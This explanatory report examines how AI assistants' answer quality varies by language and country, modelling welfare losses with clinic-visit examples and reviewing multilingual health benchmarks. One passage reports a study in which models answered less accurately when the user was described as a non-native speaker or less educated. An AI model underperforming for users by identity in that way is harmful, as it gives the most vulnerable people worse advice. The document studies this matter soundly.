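# Unequal quality of AI advice across countries: economic and welfare consequences

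## Why AI answers differ in quality between countries

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude reply in dozens of languages to almost anyone with a phone and an internet connection, but the quality of their answers varies. Someone who asks in English from Boston tends to get a more accurate answer, and one better suited to local conditions, than someone who asks an equally hard question in Amharic from Addis Ababa. An assistant is a general AI system, or a service built on one, that people ask for information or advice. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. The answer gap is the difference in quality between the answers two groups get to equally hard questions, and studies usually measure it against English.

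A mother in rural Rwanda whose two-year-old has a fever might ask an AI assistant, in spoken Kinyarwanda, what to give the child. Software first has to turn her speech into text. *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World’s Languages*, a proposal from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, describes a similar user, who is most comfortable in Kinyarwanda but uses French words for health. Recordings for training speech software are easier to collect from young men in cities than from an old woman on a bad phone line. Meta claims speech recognition for 1,600 languages, but the Center reports that supporting so many languages has not made such software reliable in local communities.

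Then the model has to interpret the sentence correctly, which is harder because *umuriro*, the everyday Kinyarwanda word for fever, also means fire. It needs medical knowledge: which signs are dangerous in a small child, and how a dose depends on weight. It also needs local information, because a feverish child in Rwanda should have a malaria test soon, and the nearest help may be a village health worker rather than a paediatrician. Finally, it has to answer in Kinyarwanda without turning "every six hours" into "six times a day". If each of these five steps went right 95% of the time, to use an invented figure, and the failures were independent, the mother would get a sound answer only about 77% of the time, even though the system did well at each step.

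### What to compare the answer with

The answer gap is the difference between the answer the mother gets and the answer a parent in Boston gets to the same question. It shows how far she is from what the technology already does for others. One can also compare her answer with her fallback, the advice or default choice she would rely on without the assistant, such as asking her own mother, a drug seller, or a nurse two hours away on foot, or waiting until morning.

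A user can get worse advice from an assistant than people in another country do and still be better off than she was without it. Suppose the Boston parent gets a sound answer 95 times in 100, the Rwandan mother gets one 80 times, and the drug seller she would otherwise have asked is right 60 times. She gets worse advice than the Boston parent but better advice than she had before. If she could have seen a nurse who is right 90 times in 100, the same assistant would make her worse off if she asked it instead of seeing the nurse. How much worse depends on the stake, which is what a person loses by acting on a wrong answer rather than a right one, and on the follow rate, which is the share of answers that users act on.

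Researchers compare models or languages using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. A benchmark can measure the gap in quality between answers in English and in another language, but it cannot show what people would have done without the AI. The best way to find that out is a field trial, an experiment in a real clinic, school, farm or firm in which chance decides who gets access to a service. If there is no trial, researchers may be able to use a natural experiment, in which events outside their control expose similar groups to different conditions, as when an outage cuts off one district but not the next. Trials often report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how spread out values are. A gain of 0.1 SD in test scores would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile.

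People's fallback sources of advice can also change. An assistant becomes everyday infrastructure when people use it routinely and other sources of advice decline or start to rely on it. For example, the radio doctor loses listeners, the district stops replacing farm advisers when they retire, and the drug seller types customers' symptoms into the same app. A mother who distrusts the assistant and goes to the health post may then get the same answer, because the nurse consults the same assistant. She no longer has a second opinion, and a single error in the model can reach everyone in the district who asks.

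### Language, place and phrasing

AI answers can be worse because of the language a person uses, how they phrase the question, or the model's lack of information about the place. Ordinary test scores don't separate these causes. A low score on questions in Nepali about Nepal might reflect poor Nepali or a lack of information about Nepal.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated the effects of language and place by testing roughly 80 models on two kinds of multiple-choice question. Some questions had answers that do not depend on culture, while others concerned one particular place and had been vetted by native speakers. The models answered both kinds in English and in the local language, across 13 languages from French and Chinese to Nepali and Telugu. The analysis assigns each question a difficulty *b* and each model an ability *θ*, estimated separately for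 each kind of question and each language, and sets the chance of a right answer at 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)). Because each question keeps the same *b* in both languages, the difference between a model's *θ* in English and in the local language, for the same kind of question, isolates the effect of switching language.

On general questions, models' ability was 0.79 lower on average in the local language than in English. With a gap that size, a model that would answer a question correctly 69% of the time in English would do so only 50% of the time in the local language. On local questions, the deficit shrank or reversed. For Telugu and Nepali, it was 1.22 on general questions and only 0.27 on local ones. For Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French, a general deficit of 0.54 became a local advantage of 0.22. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often contain local knowledge that is easier to access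 in the local language, and that weak command of the language hides it. If so, the common remedy of translating the question into English and the answer back should help with general questions, such as the pharmacology of fever, but may hurt with local ones, such as how a Rwandan clinic works.

Translation may explain some of that advantage, though. The general questions were first written in English and the local ones in the local language, so each set probably reads most naturally in the language in which models did relatively well on it. None of the 13 languages is from sub-Saharan Africa. A difference between languages also doesn't show how good the answers are in either one, since a model that has almost no information about Rwandan clinics will do equally badly in both.

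Even fluent English speakers in poorer countries can get worse answers because of where they live. A tenant in Nairobi may get a well-written answer that describes another country's eviction procedure, and a maize farmer in Ghana may get one that recommends a herbicide no local shop sells. Such answers have poor local fit, meaning that they do not suit the law, crops, medicines, prices, curriculum or services where the user lives. Users cannot detect this from the writing alone. The Center for Global Development makes the same point about medical treatment, since current systems lack information on which medicines a given community can get.

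How smoothly a model writes in a language is a poor guide even to how well it knows that language. For *M-GATE*, a benchmark covering 30 languages, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had linguists write sentences whose correctness depends on grammar that English lacks, then kept those that a panel of models was most likely to misjudge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of 53 models scored 0.36 at telling right sentences from wrong ones. Five model configurations that the team retested on ordinary mistakes scored between 0.68 and 0.94, so this is a weakness on hard cases, not general incompetence. Still, models that write smoothly in a language tended to miss its subtler errors.

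Even within a single language, the way a person phrases a question affects the answer. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, turned real Chinese prompts into English at controlled levels of fluency and ran 5,000 versions through 34 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). Misspellings mostly did not carry over into the replies, but thin content, poor organisation and a narrow vocabulary did. A one-point rise on any of these four-point fluency scales went with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the reply, on a five-point scale. That is modest, although a user who is weak in several of these areas loses more. The study covered only writing tasks and used another AI model to grade the replies, so its findings apply only indirectly to a question about fever.

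*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested whether accuracy also depends on who the user is, not only on how the user writes. It gave three models short biographies of the person asking. All three became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, when the biography described a non-native English speaker or someone with little education, and accuracy fell most when it described someone who was both. The user's country of origin also had a much larger effect when the biography mentioned little schooling. These models are now several generations old, and few people introduce themselves this way, but an assistant that stores earlier conversations may collect much the same facts.

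### Too little text to learn from

The most obvious cause of the gap is that models have so little to learn from in most languages. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or recorded speech from which a model can learn. Burkert and colleagues give each language's share of pages in a 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that they use as a rough guide to what goes into training:

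| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of web pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 |
| French | 310 | 4.61 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 |
| Tigrinya | 10 | 0.001 |

The archive has more than ten thousand English pages for every page in Kinyarwanda. Differences in the number of speakers explain little of this imbalance. Icelandic has fewer than 400,000 speakers and Tagalog has 80 million, yet Icelandic's share of the archive is nearly four times as large. The software that identifies languages probably undercounts some non-Latin scripts, including Tigrinya's, but not by enough to change the overall pattern.

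Models tend to perform worse in languages with less text on the web. The same team had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and a panel of three AI judges scored how much of the meaning survived. German scored 0.88 out of 1 and Fijian 0.29, and across all the languages the score correlated strongly with the logarithm of the language's share of the web (0.86). Maltese is an exception, scoring 0.74 even though its share of the web is about the same as Kinyarwanda's. To explain this, Burkert and colleagues point to carefully prepared parallel texts and long institutional investment in Maltese as an official language of the European Union. It seems that a modest amount of good text can make up for a large shortage of web text.

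Many languages lack good text for training models. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that even for Swahili and Burmese, much of the existing data is poor and does not represent the language or its setting well. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) add that easily available data covers only about 1,500 of the world's 7,000 languages, and that the examples developers use to teach models to follow instructions are almost entirely in English. They also describe a loop in which developers increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote and use models to grade other models. Both practices work best in languages where models are already good.

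*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of the resulting inequality. It counts the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, using archived snapshots from each December between 2020 and 2025. The distribution has a Gini index of 0.910, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one language has everything. Counting only models and datasets devoted to a single language raises the index to 0.966. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four. When languages are ranked by their number of models, the number falls gradually until about the 116th language and then steeply. Nearly all the languages above that point are official languages of a state or an international body.

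Population again accounts for only part of the pattern, about 30% of the variation among languages that have at least one model. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. Chittagonian, with 13 million speakers, has one. Occhini and colleagues stress that these counts measure effort, and a model's existence is not evidence of its quality. The site also doesn't host the closed models behind the most popular assistants. The survey is therefore good evidence of where developers direct their work, but weaker evidence of the quality of answers a Chittagonian speaker gets from a leading assistant today.

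### The cost of extra tokens

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the pieces that the model processes and that providers charge for. The tokenizer's vocabulary is a fixed list of character sequences that were frequent in a sample of text. Such samples contain a lot of English, so a common English word is often one token, while a word in the Ge'ez script of Amharic can break into many fragments, some as small as a single byte.

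Even French pays for this. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) finds that French needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English for the same content. For other languages the figure depends heavily on the tokenizer:

- Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found that Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B.
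- In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), Hindi ranges from 4.78 times English with GPT-4's old tokenizer to 1.79 times with Mistral-Nemo's. Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians type, stays at about 1.35.
- Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, reports 1.54 for Swahili, 1.88 for Kinyarwanda and 7.36 for Amharic with GPT-5's tokenizer. With Gemma 4's, Amharic drops to 2.47.

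The African figures compare tokens per word, and Somide does not correct for the fact that a language like Kinyarwanda packs into one long word what English spreads over several. For such languages, the figures probably overstate how many more tokens it takes to say the same thing.

Extra tokens raise the price, slow the reply and use up the model's working memory. In Somide's worked example, a service that handles a million long queries a month at GPT-5 prices would cost about $183,000 a year in English, $343,000 in Kinyarwanda and $1.35 million in Amharic, or roughly 1.5, 3 and 11 cents a query. A model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once has room for about 105,000 words of English but only 14,000 of Amharic. That leaves less room in Amharic for the national treatment guidelines or market prices that services often include with a query to supply local information the model lacks. Extra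 tokens may also make training more expensive. In a thought exercise in *The Token Tax* (2025), a language that needs twice as many tokens costs four times as much to train on, though this is a worst case, since only part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length.

Across 15 African languages, Somide found essentially no correlation (0.04) between a language's token ratio and GPT-4o's accuracy. GPT-4o scored 59% in Amharic, which needs the most extra tokens, while it scored 37% in Wolof, which needs few. The likely explanation, which Somide proposes but does not test, is that accuracy depends on how much training text a language has. Extra tokens therefore first raise costs for whoever pays for the service, but they can also affect users if a charity with a fixed budget responds by choosing a cheaper, weaker model.

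### English sources and weak incentives

Improving a model's Kinyarwanda would not be enough to give a mother in Rwanda good advice about her child's fever. Peppin and colleagues observe that most models reflect a largely North American view of the world, since a model can only reflect the text it has learned from. Most text about children's fevers is written for parents who have a thermometer, a pharmacy and a paediatrician they can phone. Information about what her own health post has in stock this month may not be on the web in any language.

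Few companies have much reason to collect the local information, speech and text that AI lacks. The Center for Global Development estimates that AI poorly represents the native languages and local conditions of four billion people, and warns that the poorest communities may never bring in much revenue, even for local firms. A company that paid for the data and shared it would also help its competitors. Economists call this a free-rider problem, which is why the think tank wants a funded market for language data. The customers who can pay least also often cost the most to serve, because their languages take more tokens to process.

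Occhini and colleagues' survey of 6,003 languages fits this account. It found that languages have more models when their speakers have higher levels of schooling, development and internet access, even after accounting for the amount of text and data available. This is a correlation, and rich states also spend public money on small languages, as Finland does on Saami. But 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, have fewer than three models or other language tools although they appear to meet the conditions for building more. Nigerian Pidgin has only ten models, although it has about 85 million speakers and needs barely 3% more tokens than English in Somide's sample of news text.

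## How a worse answer becomes a loss: a model with numbers

A worse answer causes a loss only when somebody acts on it, so the loss from the answer gap depends on people's decisions as well as on the models' mistakes. Economists and statisticians treat advice as a signal, a piece of evidence about something the user does not know. The standard theory of what signals are worth comes from the mathematician David Blackwell, who in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) called one signal more informative than another if, in every possible decision, a person with the first can match any result she could have reached with the second.

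*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the finished theorem, which shows that this definition is equivalent to a simpler one, that the less informative signal is a noisy copy of the more informative one. For example, if an assistant gets a yes-or-no question right 95% of the time, reversing one in nine of its answers at random makes them right 85% of the time. Someone with the 95% assistant could reverse the answers herself if it ever helped, so she can't be worse off than someone with the 85% one. A less informative signal is therefore never worth more to a user who knows how reliable it is. Even the less informative signal can't hurt her, because she can ignore it.

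Both guarantees fail if the user misjudges the assistant's reliability. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) proves something close to the converse of Blackwell's result: only a person who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires can count on better information to help her in every decision. A user who overrates an assistant doesn't revise her beliefs this way, and a simple example shows what she can lose as a result.

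### A clinic nearby

Suppose a child's illness is severe with probability 0.2. If the parents wait and the illness is severe, they lose 100. A clinic visit costs 10 and prevents that loss. (The figures are invented, and real clinics are less dependable.) Without advice, the parents lose 20 on average by waiting and 10 by visiting, so visiting is the better choice.

Now an assistant advises them to visit or to wait, and its advice is right with probability *q* whether the illness is severe or mild. If they follow it, a severe case costs 10 when the advice is right and 100 when it is wrong. A mild case costs nothing when the advice is right and a wasted 10 when it is wrong. The average cost is

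0.2 × [10*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] + 0.8 × 10(1 − *q*) = 28 − 26*q*

Following the advice costs an average of 3.3 per illness at 95% accuracy, 5.9 at 85% and 12.4 at 60%. Even perfect advice would cost 2, since one child in five still needs the visit. The break-even accuracy, at which following the advice costs the same as always visiting, is 18/26, or about 69%.

An assistant can be right more often than a coin toss and still be useless. A visit costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, so waiting makes sense only when the chance of severe illness is below 10%. If an 85% accurate assistant advises waiting, that chance falls from 20% to about 4%. If the assistant is only 60% accurate, the same advice lowers the chance only to 14%, and the parents should go to the clinic anyway. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) gives the general principle that information has no practical value unless it changes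 a choice, and that a small amount of information rarely does. The principle goes back to Radner and Stiglitz in 1984.

Farmers behave much as this predicts. In *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly assigned 250 Indian villages to receive an early forecast of the monsoon's arrival, an insurance offer or neither. Farmers whose forecast was better than they had expected cultivated more land and used more inputs. The value of an accurate forecast therefore depended on what a farmer already believed.

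Parents who know that their assistant is only 60% accurate ignore it and pay 10, as they did before, while parents who trust it pay 12.4. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes a wrong belief about how likely the AI is to be right from a wrong choice given that belief. Studies of AI advice often treat these two mistakes as one. The trusting parents choose sensibly given what they believe, so their whole loss of 2.4 comes from the wrong belief.

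### A clinic far away

Meteorologists use the same arithmetic, which they call the cost-loss model, to value weather warnings. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* uses it to explore how the benefit of forecasts varies between users. In our example, the benefit of advice also changes if the family lives far from the clinic.

Suppose a visit now costs 30, including bus fare, a day's lost wages and care for the other children. Always waiting costs 20, so without advice the parents wait. Following advice of accuracy *q* costs 44 − 38*q*.

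| | Clinic nearby (visit costs 10) | Remote clinic (visit costs 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without advice | Visit: 10 | Wait: 20 |
| Cost with 95% accurate advice | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| Cost with 85% accurate advice | 5.9 | 11.7 |
| Cost with 60% accurate advice | 12.4 | 21.2 |
| Break-even accuracy | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Gain over no advice, at 95% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Gain over no advice, at 85% | 4.1 | 8.3 |
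| Cost of getting 85% instead of 95% | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The remote family gains more from the worse assistant (8.3) than the family near the clinic gains from the better one (6.7). But the remote family also loses more from the ten-point difference in accuracy, 3.8 compared with 2.6. Poor users can therefore be the most harmed by unequal answer quality even when they gain the most from AI overall.

But as care gets harder to reach, the benefit of advice grows only up to a point. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives the rule for forecasts: their relative value peaks when the cost of protection, divided by the loss it prevents, equals the probability of the event. In this model, that happens when a visit costs 20, and advice that is 85% accurate then saves 11.2. If a visit costs 60, following that advice costs 20.4, slightly more than waiting. Advice that is 95% accurate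 would still save such a family 5.2. For people this far from care, an assistant is useful only if it is about as good as the one English speakers have. People who can't reach a clinic at all gain nothing from advice about when to go.

### Why a user might overrate the assistant

A 60% accurate assistant harms the parents near the clinic only if they believe it is more than 69% accurate. People's tendency to overrate weak evidence isn't enough on its own to make them believe this. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people clues of 16 different strengths about which of two things was true. People overrated clues that were less than about 64% accurate, treating the weakest as if they were twice as strong as they were, and underrated the strong ones. The curve fitted to their answers implies that people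 would treat a 60% accurate clue as if it were about 61% accurate, which is well below 69%.

Those volunteers, however, could work out how accurate each clue was. A mother in Rwanda has no label showing how accurate her assistant is on questions about fever in Kinyarwanda, so she has to guess from the brand, what friends report and how well the assistant writes. Fluent writing and confident wording are both poor guides. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted GPT-4o to express its certainty as it answered exam questions. When it used strongly certain phrases, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin, and its error rates in French, German and Japanese were also higher than in English. The model dates from 2024 and all five languages have plenty of text, so the figures are weak evidence about Kinyarwanda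 today. They do show that a user who has learned how often an answer with "definitely" is right in English can't assume the same accuracy in another language.

Experience corrects a mistaken belief slowly. When trusting parents follow a 60% accurate assistant's advice to wait, the child turns out to be fine six times for every time the illness is severe, so the parents see mostly good results from a tool that is costing them money. If they assume that the clinic cured the child, they also never recognize the wasted visits as mistakes. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models people who learn from past results whether to use a forecast. They benefit less from it than people who know its record, and the shortfall is greatest when the forecast's quality and the cost of protection are both moderate. An assistant that is passable in the user's language has that moderate quality.

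People can also undervalue an improvement. *Belief updating and the demand for information* (Ambuehl and Li, 2018) found in a laboratory experiment that people respond too little when a signal becomes more informative, and so undervalue good information. A company that made its Kinyarwanda answers much better might therefore gain fewer new users than it would if people fully valued the improvement.

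### From one family to a country

The two examples lead to a general sum for what the answer gap costs a population:

loss = number of questions × follow rate × difference in error rate × stake

The stake is the average extra loss from a wrong answer, weighted by how common severe and mild cases are. For the family near the clinic, missing a severe case adds 90 to the loss and a needless visit adds 10. One case in five is severe, so the average is 26, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.26 to them. For the remote family, the two figures are 70 and 30, which average 38. Their average is higher because most fevers are mild and a needless trip adds 30 rather than 10.

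Suppose families near clinics ask a million such questions a year and act on half the answers, with an error rate of 15% where English speakers would get 5%. If a unit is a dollar, they lose 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.10 × 26, or $1.3 million a year, compared with getting English-quality answers. They are still about $2 million a year better off than with no assistant, since each of the 500,000 answers they act on saves them $4.10. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) argues that developers should aim to improve on what a person achieves alone, after counting the cost of giving the advice, rather than rely on the model's score by itself.

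Multiplying the national averages for each factor would give the wrong sum if, for instance, people with the most to lose also got the worst answers. The sum also leaves out three groups of people.

People who don't use the assistant ask no questions, so they add nothing to the sum. A remote family that doesn't use it loses 20, while one with English-quality advice loses 7.9. The difference of 12.1 is more than three times the loss that the answer gap causes a remote family that follows worse advice. Some of these families are right not to use the assistant, because one below the break-even accuracy would harm them, but they still lack the better advice that others get. Many people don't use AI because they lack a phone, data or electricity, so the answer gap accounts for only part of this loss.

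Other people switch to English. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, studied 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use four languages. About 74% mainly spoke the local creole, Papiamentu or Papiamento, with their families, and 60% mainly used Dutch at university. With AI, 67% mostly used English, although it was not the most used language in any other part of their lives. Bush and colleagues suggest that the students expected chatbots to work best in English, but the study didn't test this. Students can also switch languages more easily than most people.

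Switching to English recovers only part of the loss. Suppose a parent would get advice that is 85% accurate in her own language, but only 90% accurate in English because some detail gets lost. Switching lowers her cost from 5.9 to 4.6. If the time she spends writing in English, or the fee she pays a neighbour to do it, is worth more than 1.3, she is better off using her own language. Zhang and colleagues also found that English had less of an advantage, and sometimes none, for questions about local services. If she does switch, a usage log would record her as an English speaker and wouldn't show the remaining gap.

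The third group is people whose fallback gets worse. Suppose families start to ask an assistant before going to the clinic, the nearby clinic loses patients and closes, and the next one costs 30 to reach. With 85% accurate advice, a family's cost rises from 5.9 to 11.7, which is more than the 10 it paid before AI existed. But a trial conducted after the closure would find the assistant twice as valuable as before, because it would compare the family with neighbours who had neither the assistant nor a nearby clinic. With 95% accurate advice, the family would pay 7.9, which is still less than the original 10. The answer gap can therefore determine whether such a community ends up better off.

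### Could AI wear away the knowledge it draws on?

The closing clinic is hypothetical, but *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how a fallback might decay. It assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own case. A person who works something out for herself learns about her own case and adds a little to the shared knowledge. AI advice about her case gives her less reason to make that effort. She makes a better decision today but adds less to the shared knowledge, and nobody makes up the difference because no one is paid to contribute.

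In the model, shared knowledge eventually falls to zero if the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough. Welfare first rises with the AI's accuracy and can then fall. More effective pooling of what people learn always helps. As real-world signs, Acemoglu and colleagues cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) also finds that, under certain conditions, better assistance lowers total welfare because more people remain unskilled.

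*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) replies that whether this happens depends on how much people reduce their effort. That effort is voluntary for a programmer who might post an answer online, but part of the job for a nurse who examines a child. Stack Overflow and Wikipedia are also weak evidence about clinics or farm advisers. Still, the model suggests that small language communities are at greater risk, because fewer people pool what they learn. It also creates a trade-off, since the danger grows as the AI gets more accurate. That is a better reason to keep paying nurses and farm advisers, and to record what they learn, than to leave people with bad answers now.

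### Errors that millions share

Calculating the loss from the number of questions, the follow rate, the error rate and the stake treats every wrong answer as a separate event, but people who use the same model get many of the same wrong answers.

Suppose 10,000 families ask the same question of advisers who are each right 85% of the time. If the advisers err independently, close to 1,500 families get a wrong answer. If all the families rely on one model that is also right 85% of the time and gives them all the same answer, there is a 15% chance that all 10,000 get a wrong answer. The expected number of wrong answers is 1,500 either way, so the sum still gives the right expected loss as long as one family's loss doesn't depend on what happens to the others. But it often does, because a farmer who plants the wrong seed can borrow grain from a neighbour unless the neighbour followed the same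 advice.

Independent second opinions can make up for weak answers. If three independent advisers are each right 85% of the time, their majority view is right 94% of the time, almost as good as the 95% assistant. Three copies of one model add far less because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model on 50 forecasting questions, where 1 would mean that they always failed together. With a correlation of *ρ*, ten forecasters are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9*ρ*) independent ones, or about 1.4 in this case. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single copy. The same arithmetic applies to medical advice, although these figures come from forecasting.

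Economists and computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each institution that adopts it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judges would. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues measured the extent to which systems built from shared parts fail the same individuals. If assistants follow that pattern, speakers of a poorly served language would get worse answers about fever, eviction and school fees from every service built on the same model. In the theoretical model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), local systems trained on nearby or specialised sources reliably improve what people learn, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

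However, a developer can correct a shared error for everyone at once by fixing the model, while a drug seller may repeat the same mistake until he retires without finding out. For the developer to fix it, somebody has to notice the error, report it in a language the developer's staff can read, and be important enough for the developer to act. English speakers are more likely to meet all three conditions, so the same mistake is likely to last longer in Kinyarwanda.

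### Two kinds of error

The fever example also assumes that the assistant's miss rate for severe cases equals its false-alarm rate. The two rates can differ, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show by how much. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two possibilities, one can compare signals by these two kinds of error.

Suppose 20 of 100 sick children near the clinic are severely ill, and an assistant gives the right advice for 85 of the 100. The average loss per child from following its advice is 3.5 if all 15 errors are false alarms, but 15.5 if they are all missed severe cases, which is much worse than having no assistant. Telling every family to wait would be right for 80% of the children but lead to an average loss of 20, while sending every child to the clinic would be right for only 20% and lead to a loss of 10.

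Deaths linked to weather forecasts show the same imbalance. *Fatal Errors*, which uses twelve years of US deaths and forecasts, found that mortality rises when a forecast is too mild but doesn't fall when a forecast is too extreme. It estimates that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year. False alarms also do harm. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes a penalty for repeated false alarms, because people stop trusting the warnings. A remote family that has paid 30 for a needless trip may not go the next time. An estimate of the answer gap's cost therefore needs two error rates for each language, one for missed dangers and one for false alarms, and the size of the loss from each kind of error.

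### Checking the answer

A user who spots a wrong answer can avoid the loss from it. The calculation accounts for this only if it uses a lower follow rate for wrong answers than for right ones, instead of a single average. Suppose that families near a clinic in Boston and in Rwanda could each catch half of their assistant's errors and then do the right thing. The effective error rates would fall from 5% and 15% to 2.5% and 7.5%, and the loss from the gap would halve, from 2.6 to 1.3. Now suppose the Boston family catches half and the Rwandan family only a fifth, because it has less to read in its own language and nobody to phone. The loss from the gap is then about 2.5, almost as much as if neither family checked anything.

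Good advice can also discourage checking. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who receives AI advice, knows exactly how reliable it is, and then decides how much more to find out before acting. The advice never makes her final decisions worse on average when there are only two possibilities, such as severe and mild, but it can when there are three. In the paper's example, treatment helps a severely ill patient a lot and a low-risk patient a little, but harms a patient with a condition that rules it out. The decision maker would order tests first if she had no AI, but the advice can seem decisive enough that she skips tests that would have improved her decision.

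Chen and colleagues leave the cost of the tests out of their measure, so she may still think the time she saved was worth it, but a patient who gets the wrong treatment would not. They also prove that wherever this kind of harm is possible, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first makes decisions worse and only later makes them better. A child's fever has more than two possible causes, such as malaria, pneumonia or a passing virus, and a somewhat better answer could persuade the parents not to get a malaria test.

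## Tests of health answers in different languages

Estimating the economic and welfare effects of the gap in answer quality requires error rates for the same questions in different languages. In most health tests, researchers take questions with agreed answers, often from medical exams, translate them, put each version to the same model and mark every reply against the same key. A lower score in Swahili than in English should therefore come from the language.

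This design assumes that translation hasn't changed the question and that the right answer is the same everywhere. It also doesn't test whether the advice suits local conditions. A question from a Spanish licensing exam is still about Spanish medicine when translated into Zulu, so a good score in Zulu is no evidence that the model can identify the drugs a South African clinic stocks.

In *Better to Ask in English* (2024), Jin and colleagues introduced XLingEval, an early test comparing answers in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. They found that answers were less correct and less consistent outside English. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but later studies kept the basic method.

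### How large the gap is

Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, asked seven models to judge 1,975 statements about food and health that British or EU regulators have authorised, for example that calcium is needed for normal bones. Each model judged each statement three times in each of 21 languages, and the study used the majority verdict. Average accuracy was about 97% in English, 98% in Portuguese, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. Accuracy tended to fall as a language's grammar differed more from English, most steeply for Mistral and Phi-4, two open-weight models.

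Every one of these statements is true, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The Persian result means that models wrongly rejected about one true claim in nine, but the test did not measure how often they would have accepted a quack remedy. It covered the 20 languages most used on the web plus Hindi, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa.

Garg and Fetzer also gave the models 9,088 English statements about public health that journalists had rated true or false. The models were wrong between 28% and 44% of the time. About 63% of the true-or-false statements in the original collection are true, so calling every statement true would be wrong roughly 37% of the time, less often than the weakest model. Models did best on claims about COVID-19 and worst on general health and on sentences from scientific abstracts. In English, switching from regulators' statements to claims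 in circulation raised the error rate far more than switching from English to Persian did on the regulators' statements. The answers English speakers get are therefore not a gold standard, even though English speakers are better served.

In the largest comparison so far, *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 9,670 questions to 56 models in 12 languages, five times each, and collected more than 32 million replies. Some questions were multiple choice, and others asked whether one clinical statement follows from another. Averaged over all the languages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 77.3%, and the best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 74.7%. Nearly every model did markedly worse in the four African languages, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

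Those four languages lagged whether the original questions were in English or Spanish. Among languages with plenty of text, the gaps were much smaller when Yang and colleagues started with Spanish questions and compared each language with Spanish. Part of English's usual lead over French or Japanese may therefore come from testing with questions first written in English, but this can't explain the results in Yoruba.

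*HealMed* (2026), a smaller benchmark, gives a clearer idea of the gap's size. Chen, Gao and colleagues selected 1,000 questions from the same sources as Yang and colleagues, and two medical experts fluent in both languages checked every translation. In all, 23 physicians and other experts worked on the benchmark over two years. On the 600 questions with fixed answers, 14 models scored on average 2 to 4 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15 lower in Swahili and 29 lower in Zulu.

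Those averages conceal large differences between models. The table shows the accuracy of eight of them, averaged over the six sets of questions with fixed answers:

| Model | Type | English (%) | Swahili (%) | Zulu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Commercial | 84 | 83 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Commercial | 89 | 85 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Commercial | 89 | 85 | 79 |
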